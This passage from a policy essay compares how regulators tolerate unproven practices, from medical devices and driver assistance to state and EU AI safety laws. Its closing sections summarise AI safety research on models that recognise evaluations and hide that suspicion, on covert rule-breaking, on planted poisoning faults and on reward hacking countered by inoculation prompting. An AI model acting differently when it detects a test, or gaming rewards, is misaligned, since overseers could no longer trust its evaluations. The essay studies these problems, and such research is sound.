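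The clinic in Tyler, Texas, where two of the patients were overdosed, had treated more than 500 people on its Therac-25 before the first accident there. By the rule of thumb, treating 500 patients without harm rules out only a rate of harm above about one in 170.

American law now has a procedure for carrying evidence from one version of a device to the next. Since 2022 the FDA has had explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which a device maker describes its future changes and how it will test them. Changes within the plan then need no new application. In 2017 the agency also began a pilot with nine firms to try assessing companies instead of products, but in 2022 it concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law. Change control plans seem more promising, but they apply to devices that the FDA has reviewed. With a tolerated product, usually nobody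 outside the company has checked either the first version or the plan for changing it.

### The FDA's draft software policy

The FDA published a draft policy on medical software in 1987 and revised it in 1989. The agency regulated software built into a machine like the Therac-25 along with the machine. It proposed to leave many stand-alone programs unregulated if there would be "competent human intervention" before the program could affect anyone's health. A program that suggested a diagnosis to a doctor could qualify, because the doctor could reject the suggestion.

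The FDA never finalised its draft policy on medical software, but companies and officials relied on it until the agency withdrew it in 2005. By then medical software had become far more varied, and the FDA said the draft no longer covered it adequately. The agency did not issue final detailed guidance on mobile medical apps until 2013.

The legal scholar Nathan Cortez uses this history in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) to argue against prolonged informal regulation. He was answering Tim Wu, who had defended informal warnings and guidance as a sensible way to handle an industry that is changing too fast for rules. Cortez accepts that agencies may need to proceed this way for a short time, but he objects that the provisional policy becomes the default and makes it hard for the agency to do anything stricter. He would rather agencies make binding rules early and use timing devices,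 such as expiry dates, to guard against mistakes.

It is less clear that the FDA's draft was a bad policy. A binding rule from 1989 would have been written for programs on desktop computers and might have aged just as badly. Congress adopted a similar idea in 2016, when it excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the software lets the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendation. Defenders of the draft can say that Congress agreed with it, though Cortez could answer that Congress was unlikely to choose anything else after three decades of leniency.

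The evidence for the assumption that a doctor will catch the software's mistakes is not encouraging. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that the FDA had not authorised, made by the records company Epic, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The program raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and doctors could reject the false ones, but it missed 67% of the sepsis cases, which left doctors with no warning to review.

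Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it, and overhauled the model the following year. The overhaul may have improved the model, but it also meant that the best independent study now described an old version.

### Driver assistance on American roads

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate on some roads while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. American carmakers don't need approval to sell it. They certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, which don't include a performance test for partial automation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can seek a recall if it finds a defect. In Europe, carmakers need approval before sale.

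NHTSA learned early how hard it is to judge such a system from the maker's data. In January 2017 it closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it had opened after a fatal crash in Florida. In its report, NHTSA calculated from Tesla's figures that the rate of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed the steering feature. Tesla cited the figure as evidence that Autopilot was safe.

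A small research firm, Quality Control Systems, sued for the underlying data and published its analysis in 2019. For most of the 43,781 cars, some of the mileage before or after installation was missing or unclear. Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose 59% after installation. That doesn't prove the feature was dangerous, since those cars were only 13% of the total and may have been unusual, but the data didn't support the 40% figure. NHTSA had already said, more than a year after the figure began circulating, that it never assessed how effective the feature was.

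### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered carmakers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The first data release covered about ten months and 392 crashes, of which 273 involved Teslas and 90 Hondas.

The order didn't require companies to report how many miles people drove with the systems on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate or tell whether Tesla's system was three times as dangerous as Honda's. The companies' crash counts are also hard to compare because Tesla's cars automatically send the company data on many crashes, while other carmakers may learn of one only when a customer complains. Even Tesla's count is incomplete. NHTSA later found that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, which make up only about 18% of crashes reported to the police.

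The reports are better for spotting a recurring type of crash, which NHTSA can then investigate without knowing the overall rate. In an investigation that ended in April 2024, the agency examined 956 crashes involving Autopilot and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen. Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 by sending them new software with more warnings to pay attention. Crashes continued after the update, so NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the fix worked.

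Customers using driving software can cover enough miles to provide useful evidence about its safety. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was at least as safe as the average American driver. (This applies the 3/*n* rule to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.) A test fleet of 100 cars would need more than 12 years to drive that far. But if two million customers each used partial automation for 1,000 miles a month, they would drive two billion miles a month. At the average death rate, about 22 people would die each month, enough for an analyst to notice a large change fairly soon. The analyst would still need to account for road type and car age, because people mostly use these systems on motorways, which are safer than other roads, and in newer cars.

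### What insurers found

In July 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and an affiliated data institute published studies of partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars. They found no convincing evidence that it prevented more crashes than simpler safety features already did. Some Nissans with the system crashed less often, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers would seldom have used the system, so something else about the cars was probably responsible.

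The insurers' data also have gaps, since a claim normally doesn't show whether the driver had switched the system on. A benefit during the few hours when people use it could disappear in the average. But the same kind of research easily detected the benefit of automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent. Jessica Cicchino of the Institute found in 2017 that it cut the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front by about half. If partial automation had nearly as large an effect, the insurers would probably have seen some sign of it.

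In 2024 NHTSA finalised a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars, while it continued to leave partial automation to the carmakers. This is a sensible use of the scale from toleration to requirement, because the agency required the feature supported by evidence.

NHTSA has been inconsistent about collecting evidence on driver-assistance systems. In April 2025 it loosened its reporting order, so that companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car was towed, and had five days to report instead of one. That October it opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's more advanced system had run red lights or driven against traffic. At the start of 2026, carmakers could still sell such systems without approval, and nobody outside the companies could routinely calculate how often cars using them crashed.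 Requiring carmakers to report miles driven, broken down by software version and type of road, would help more than collecting more detail about individual crashes.

### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

The FDA has recently designed a form of toleration with data collection built in. Its pilot for digital health devices is called TEMPO, short for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, and opened to applicants on 2 January 2026. A maker whose device lacks authorisation can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while it collects data on how the device performs. The terms are in the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025):

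- The FDA expects to select up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Two cover heart, kidney and metabolic disease at earlier and later stages, and the others cover chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression or anxiety.
- A clinician must supervise the patient's care, and the device must not pose a potential for serious risk.
- The maker is asked for data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed, and that there is a reasonable expectation of benefit.
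- It proposes performance goals, a statistical plan and a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months, on injuries, new risks and progress.
- It is expected to use the data to apply for marketing authorisation. Selection is no sign that the FDA will grant it.

The toleration applies only inside ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model that pays organisations for improving patients' health instead of paying for each service. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the same device offered for the same purpose elsewhere is outside the pilot and generally needs authorisation. This limit still allows wide use. Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions* (2026) reports that ACCESS started on 5 July 2026, that 160 organisations are now enrolled, and that three in four people on Medicare qualify for at least one of its programmes.

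On paper, TEMPO improves considerably on the FDA's faecal transplant policy, under which officials said they could not require data. It is also stricter than pure toleration, because the agency screens the devices first. It resembles conditional permission, which the agency grants through non-enforcement.

Lawyers disagree about how much companies gain. The law firm Morgan Lewis argues in *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* that getting paid was always a bigger problem than authorisation, since the FDA already leaves many wellness products alone and many low-risk studies don't need its prior approval. But the firm sees one valuable benefit in being able to sell and charge for a device that would otherwise be investigational. If so, TEMPO gives companies, unlike stool banks, a reason to collect data and to keep collecting it for as long as possible.

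### Consent in the pilot

The rules that the FDA may agree not to enforce include its regulations on informed consent in research and on ethics committee review. This is surprising because the scheme is meant to collect data on unproven devices. The FDA insisted on informed consent even under its faecal transplant policy.

Medicare has a partial substitute in the "enhanced consent" that organisations must obtain when they use a TEMPO device, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* explains. Patients must be told that the device "is participating in an FDA pilot" and that certain data will go to the agency. As quoted, the condition doesn't require anyone to tell patients that the device might not work. A patient who hears only that her device is in an FDA pilot might well trust it more. Adding a sentence on what is still unknown, like the ones Schwartz and Woloshin tested, would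 take little effort.

The agency decides case by case which requirements not to enforce, so some participants may still have to follow the ordinary consent and ethics rules. It has not made clear whether its first participant must follow them.

### The first participant

That participant is Dexcom, which makes wearable glucose sensors. The FDA (2026) announced its selection on 22 July 2026. Dexcom's Glucose Health Program combines glucose readings with tailored guidance and what the agency calls "AI insights". It is meant to help screen people for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and may also help people with prediabetes control their blood sugar. As of early October 2026, Dexcom seems to be the only company selected, out of a possible 40 or so, and the FDA has published no results.

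The FDA states fairly clearly in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. The press release was warmer in tone, with a senior FDA official saying that "access to the right technology at the right time can be life-changing".

Dexcom (2026) issued its own press release the same day, announcing in the headline that it was the first company selected. It described TEMPO as designed to evaluate technologies "that improve chronic disease management", although the pilot is meant to test whether they do. This is much milder than Upstart's claim about its approval rates, and Dexcom did say that the purpose was to generate evidence. But the FDA's notice has no general ban on companies advertising their selection, whereas the CFPB briefly adopted one in 2025.

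### Whether TEMPO can answer its own question

The notice calls for performance goals but not for a comparison group. Suppose a company enrols people whose blood sugar was high at their last test and finds that it is lower six months later. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because a more ordinary reading tends to follow an unusually high one, and some patients will have started a diet or a new drug. Rebiotix's placebo groups showed how often patients do well without the product.

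Payment may add to the problem. A manufacturer can itself be an ACCESS participant, in which case Medicare pays it partly according to the outcomes of patients using its own device, giving it a second reason to want good results. Medicare says it will publish outcomes adjusted for how ill each organisation's patients were. This should help outsiders check the results, but the figures cover all of the organisation's care, not just the device.

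The notice also doesn't cover updates. The FDA said at the launch that it had designed the pilot to suit the "rapid and iterative nature" of digital health, but its list of requested information doesn't include a record of software versions. If a maker updates its program monthly, a six-month report could average the results of six different versions. The agency could fix this within the existing pilot by asking makers to report results by version and to give major updates to a random half of users first.

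It would be harder to settle how a device's time in the pilot ends. Hogan Lovells notes that the FDA has not said how long a device may stay in the pilot, how a maker leaves it or what happens if the data are inconclusive or negative. Expecting the company to apply for authorisation is a good start, because it makes the company responsible for producing evidence. But a company with poor results has a strong incentive to delay applying, and a clinic that has built its care around the device will not want to lose it. The FDA could still set an end date easily, while the pilot has one participant and no results.

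## How AI laws treat unproven safety techniques

The FDA screens each device before letting it into TEMPO, but European and American officials have no similar screening for the methods that AI developers use to stop their most powerful models from causing disasters. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They also train it to refuse harmful requests, and they monitor how customers use it. Nobody has established how much these methods reduce the danger, so they are unvalidated safety practices. Large developers usually describe them in a *safety framework*, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

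The newest AI laws treat a developer's safety framework differently from the techniques it describes. California and New York, for example, require large developers to have a framework, but the developers choose the techniques, and officials neither approve nor reject them.

### Europe's Code of Practice

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The evaluations must reflect "the state of the art". A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Otherwise it must persuade the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

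The Commission and the member states endorsed the Code in August 2025 as an adequate way to show compliance, but they endorsed a procedure rather than any particular technique. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework, decides how much risk is acceptable, justifies that decision and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

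The drafters also wrote that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Meeting a future European technical standard would count for more, because officials would have to presume that the developer was complying.

Requiring developers to use the "state of the art" is awkward when nobody has validated any method. The drafters defined best practice as whatever developers themselves accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks, and the state of the art as the frontier of research beyond that. Both definitions compare methods with one another. Suppose three tests for a dangerous ability detect it in 20%, 30% and 40% of the models that have it. A developer that uses the third test is using the state of the art, although it misses most of those models. In practice nobody knows the percentages, so even the ranking is partly a matter of opinion.

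A requirement that changes with the research at least avoids making a poor method permanent. The drafters also wanted officials to recognise alternative methods that are equally safe or safer. American mines face a similar test when they ask for a waiver, but the test is harder to apply to AI because nobody can measure how much safety the usual method provides.

### The first year of the Code

When the duties began, the AI Office said it would treat companies that had signed the Code as acting in good faith, and help them comply, even if they did not carry out every commitment at once. Companies that had not signed could expect more requests for information.

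The Commission had no power to fine these developers until 2 August 2026, so its promise of restraint involved little enforcement discretion. The promise still gave companies a reason to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it considers commitments under the Code when setting the amount. These powers were two months old in early October 2026, so it was too early to know how the Commission would treat a company that follows the Code but relies on a weak test. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

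### Publication without approval in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

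The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must address "catastrophic" risks, meaning that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

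A framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines dangerous thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one and how it uses outside assessors. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, name any tests or provide for officials to approve the framework. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current "disclosure statement", which identifies the company's owners, addresses and contacts rather than its safety methods.

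New York requires AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that commits to an unproven technique in its framework must therefore use it, even though the state tolerates the technique without endorsing it.

A company that promises ten tests before each release and runs only eight breaks the law, even if it is more careful than a compliant company that promises three and runs them all. Developers thus have a reason to promise little or write vaguely. Publication may discourage this, since journalists and rivals can compare the frameworks. A company can change its methods as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

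Following the framework doesn't protect a New York developer from lawsuits over harm. The Act leaves existing rights and remedies in place, and SB 53 gives no such protection. New York also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule is narrower than the advertising ban the CFPB briefly adopted in 2025, because a developer may still truthfully announce that it complies with New York law.

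### What auditors will check in Illinois

In 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely tracks the other two, with several additions. The most important is a yearly independent audit, which no other American law had required of frontier AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

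The audits begin in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

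Under the Illinois law, the auditor has to judge whether the company has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls. The auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without asking whether those tests can detect the danger. Inspections of American medical laboratories have a similar gap. The Illinois audit could still catch a company that skips its tests or invents results.

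The audit provisions give no legal defence to a company that passes an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate version from May, stated that the new duties would not limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law.

A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, takes the opposite approach. As introduced, it would free a developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did at least $1 billion in damage. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a report on the results. The protection would not apply if the developer had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

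The bill would also let a developer with a similar protocol qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements under the AI Act's article on codes of practice. Illinois would then be treating a European code as stronger evidence than the code's own drafters did.

### How California dropped a legal shield

California's legislators also considered a legal shield in a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the bill's successive versions. At first, private organisations chosen by the state attorney general would have certified AI models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, these organisations would also have certified that developers exercised "heightened care".

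Suppose a certified model gives someone dangerous advice, and the injured person sues the developer. The certificate would have had a different effect in each version:

- At first it was an affirmative defence, so the developer could defeat the claim by showing that the model was certified when the injury happened.
- Later it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to disprove.
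- In the law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, an audit to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit, as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows. The court weighs it along with the other evidence.

Supporters of the shield thought it would persuade developers to take more care. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* favoured limited protection for companies that could document a genuine effort to meet independent standards. Pillsbury, a law firm, told clients that certification might bring "legal protection and reputational advantage". The supporters had a point, because few companies will pay for an audit that gains them nothing. But a certifier without a validated test can't tell which models are safe, and a full defence would have left injured people to bear the losses from its mistakes.

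The legislature cut the bill back again on 24 August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of a planned AI safety commission and of provisions requiring the state to write safety standards, but still called the remaining scheme premature. By 2028 a state agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks, but companies do not have to hire them.

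The agency must also state prominently on its website that publishing these criteria does not mean the state recommends or endorses any AI system or model. The disclaimer does not cover verifiers, and it hardly could, since designating verifiers means vouching for their expertise. Officials can check verifiers' qualifications and independence, but they will struggle to judge their skill with methods that nobody has validated. Readers who learn that a state-designated expert has examined a model will probably think better of the model too.

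### A registration number in every advertisement

The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. The state's online registry must carry a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement of the auditor.

California will require auditors to display their registration number on all advertising for these audits, publicizing their link with the state. The CFPB, by contrast, tried to stop firms from advertising its letters. Customers can use the number to look up an auditor, much as they would a builder's licence, but they will see the disclaimer only if they visit the registry.

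AB 1405 requires each audit report to describe what the auditor left out and any serious gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. This is far more informative than a statement that the state endorses nobody. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The first accounts of the two laws show how easily readers can overestimate the state's role. The journalist Richard Ramos reported that the governor's office called them the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI. That is a fair description of rules for auditors, but someone skimming it could conclude that California had written safety standards for AI, which the legislature had just declined to do. On 15 September, GovBuddy still displayed a summary, marked as verified, in which a state commission would oversee AI development. The site had probably failed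 to update an old summary, but readers would have got the same false impression.

### The White House accord and the UK's evaluations

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

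The accord doesn't approve any safety technique or change anyone's legal duties. It may still make the companies' methods seem more legitimate than a state law does, because far more people will see a president sign a document beside chief executives than will read a statute. Because nobody can enforce the accord, officials also have no routine way to correct a company that overstates what it has agreed to or achieved.

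The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator and can't block a release. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under the institute's former name, states that the institute's tests are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

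Developers often mention this testing in the documents they publish with a new model. Readers can reasonably treat it as weak evidence in the model's favour, because the institute might have found a serious fault that the company then fixed. But they would be wrong to treat it as a pass, since the institute sets no pass mark. As with Upstart, though, the government's caveat is in a different document from the company's mention of the government.

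### Where each regime falls on the scale

| Regime | Official view of the techniques | What a developer gains by complying |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Tolerated within an endorsed procedure | An easier way to show compliance, and possibly a lower fine |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Openly tolerated; the framework itself is compulsory | No penalty, but no shield against lawsuits |
| Illinois' audit law | Openly tolerated; an auditor checks compliance | No penalty, and an audit report to show the public |
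| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Openly tolerated; the state designates or registers auditors | An audit that a court may weigh as evidence |
| White House accord | No legal position | Publicity |
| UK institute's tests | No legal position; the institute tests but does not certify | Technical findings, and a government body to name |

Illinois could move closer to endorsement without passing another law. Its emergency management agency must designate federal rules that are substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that meets those rules then counts as complying in Illinois. The agency would be endorsing the federal rules, but still not any particular safety technique. The White House accord seems unlikely to qualify, because the federal document must require independent audits and a voluntary promise doesn't require them.

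### Does a statute make frameworks look adequate?

Defenders of publication rules argue that safety methods are changing too fast for officials to choose among them. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic warned that rigid government standards would do harm because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic would have to follow such standards, so it has an interest in flexibility. But the history of inoculation supports the argument, because early inoculators made deep cuts that later practitioners abandoned.

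The state laws let developers replace one test with another, but not change the framework's basic structure. In New York, every framework must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess whether models have reached them and apply safeguards in response. This assumes that developers can recognise a dangerous capability in time. If they can't, because a model hides what it can do or the tests are poor, they may change the tests, but the law will still require the same kind of framework.

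Critics of naming frameworks in law worry that readers will assume the frameworks are adequate. New York's legislators gave this worry some support by calling frameworks "an industry best practice" in the Act's findings. The phrase may mean only that leading companies publish frameworks, but most people would take it to mean that frameworks work. The legislators also wrote in the findings that not every developer discloses enough to protect the public, so any praise for the companies was qualified.

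The critics' best evidence comes from employment law. *When Organizations Rule* (Lauren Edelman and colleagues, 2011) studied American court decisions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more willing to treat an employer's grievance procedure or equal-opportunity policy as a sign of fair treatment, without asking whether it worked. No statute required this. Companies had adopted the procedures so widely that having them came to look like obeying the law.

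The same could happen in California, where courts may now consider an AI audit but needn't accept it as proof of care. The first judges may ask hard questions about what the auditor tested, but later judges may not after hundreds of clean audits. The parallel is imperfect because discrimination cases are common, while AI disasters on the scale that the state laws cover would be rare and would each attract far more scrutiny than an ordinary dispute over a promotion. Still, the study is a reason to think that refusing companies a formal defence may not stop courts from deferring to their frameworks.

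### How developers describe their compliance

In February 2026, Fortune reported an early public accusation under SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

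OpenAI and its critics disputed what the company had promised. Even if the attorney general had sued and won, the court would not have had to decide whether the missing safeguards made a model safer. Someone who read only OpenAI's statement that it complied could easily have thought that somebody had decided that question.

Anthropic has separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for California's SB 53 and said it would keep its older, voluntary safety policy as a statement of what it thinks good practice should be. This helps careful readers see which commitments are legally binding. But the company can presumably fall short of the voluntary policy without breaking its legal framework, so "we comply with California law" may mean less than people familiar with the older policy expect.

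Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how people understand such claims, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could tell half of the participants that a model's developer complies with New York's AI safety law, and tell the rest the same thing plus a sentence explaining that no official has judged whether the developer's safety methods work. They could then ask everyone how safe they think the model is. The medical studies suggest that the extra sentence would help more than the bare disclaimers that California has ordered its officials to publish.

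## Whether toleration can produce evidence about AI safety techniques

A clearer disclaimer would tell people that nobody has validated AI developers' safety techniques, but it wouldn't help anyone validate them. Developers already use these techniques on models that millions of people rely on, so in principle that experience could show which ones work. In the earlier cases, people learned from a practice in use mainly when five conditions held:

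| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The practice stays the same long enough to study | Intubation boxes were simple objects that hardly changed | Upstart wanted to change its lending model faster than officials could study it |
| People can measure the outcome | Inoculated patients lived or died within weeks | Serious fires at nuclear plants were too rare to test manual actions |
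| There is a comparison group | Jurin set deaths after inoculation beside deaths from natural smallpox | The American plasma programme had no untreated group |
| Harm is limited and reversible | Hospitals could drop the boxes and still had masks | Leaded petrol exposed whole populations for decades |
| Someone has to report the results | Carmakers had to report serious crashes | Doctors who gave faecal transplants did not have to report how patients fared |

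The boxes came closest to meeting all five conditions, and the FDA withdrew its permission within months. A regulator may still have good reasons to tolerate a practice that meets none of them, but it shouldn't expect to learn whether the practice works.

### How developers test a model before release

Developers run two main kinds of test. In a capability test, they give the model tasks that a dangerous user might want done, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and compare its score with a threshold. In a behaviour test, they put the model in an invented situation where it could do harm and count how often it does.

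Jose and Stastny (2026) used a typical behaviour test in *Shallow Beliefs*. The model works as an assistant at a trading firm and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager turns out to have broken financial rules. The model can frame a colleague by making up a violation. They ran the scenario 100 times, and a second model read the transcripts and flagged those in which the assistant did this.

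The result is useful only if the model would act the same way at a real firm. Capability tests are easier to check, since users often discover after release that a model can do something it failed to do in testing. If a model behaves well in invented situations but badly in a few real ones, the bad behavior could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Models that recognise tests

There is good evidence that models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models by training a simple classifier on their internal activity. Given a random pair of one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use it.

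Models don't always write down their suspicion that they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude Mythos Preview during behaviour tests and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that it suspected a test but didn't mention this in its written reasoning. A tester who read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

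It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models also took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test, so the researchers couldn't rule out that recognition explained part of the improvement.

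Other researchers have found a much smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave about the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The results could therefore all be right if some models act on what they recognise and others do not, so a tester would have to find out which kind she has.

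The error can also make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Suppose a model would do harm in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 29% of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 7.1%. If the next version recognises 65%, they will measure 3.5%. The problem will seem to have halved, although the model's behaviour in real situations hasn't changed. So even when a developer uses the same test every year, the results may not be comparable.

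One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was more informative than a pass would have been. Researchers may also be able to correct for this recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. But this requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers don't have.

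### Testing the tests

A comparison group for a test would be models with known faults. Researchers can create a fault on purpose and see whether the test detects it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues in effect did this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o on thousands of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Models trained on narrow bad behaviour often start to behave badly in unrelated ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. This model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions for detecting it. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip so that it mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

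The researchers knew to ask about fish because they had chosen the recipes. A tester who didn't know to ask about them would have passed the model. Regulators could ask developers to hide faults in models and report what share a separate team of testers catches. The figure would be imperfect, since planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but developers usually report no such figure now.

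### How inoculation prompting works

The second technique, *inoculation prompting*, changes how developers train a model rather than how they examine it. During training, developers often reward a model when its work passes an automatic check. The model may learn to cheat, for example by writing a program that prints the expected answers without solving the problem. This *reward hacking* can lead to emergent misalignment.

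Improving the check is often difficult or expensive. With inoculation prompting, the developer instead adds an instruction to the training tasks, telling the model that it may cheat or even asking it to. The model still learns from the cheating examples. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the model should cheat less than if it had learned from the same examples without the instruction.

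Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, think this works because the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising. On their account, training changes the model's general behaviour to fit the cheating, but changes it less when an instruction already explains the cheating.

### The 2025 experiments

Tan and colleagues began with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and later removed it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

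The researchers then tried the method on three sets of training examples that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure computer code and reward hacking. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour in all three. In the insecure code experiment, a similar-looking line that didn't mention the fault did not have this effect, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

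Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same idea at about the same time in *Inoculation Prompting*. They used smaller models and four kinds of bad behaviour, and averaged most of their results over at least five training runs. In one experiment, every training example was a program that cheated, but with two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had apparently learned how to write code from the examples without learning to cheat.

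But small changes in wording made a large difference. The researchers trained a model with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to stop it from flattering users who had made a mistake. This worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

Wichers and colleagues tested the technique only in training where a model imitates written examples. They left open whether it works in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks itself and gets rewards.

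### Replications and failures

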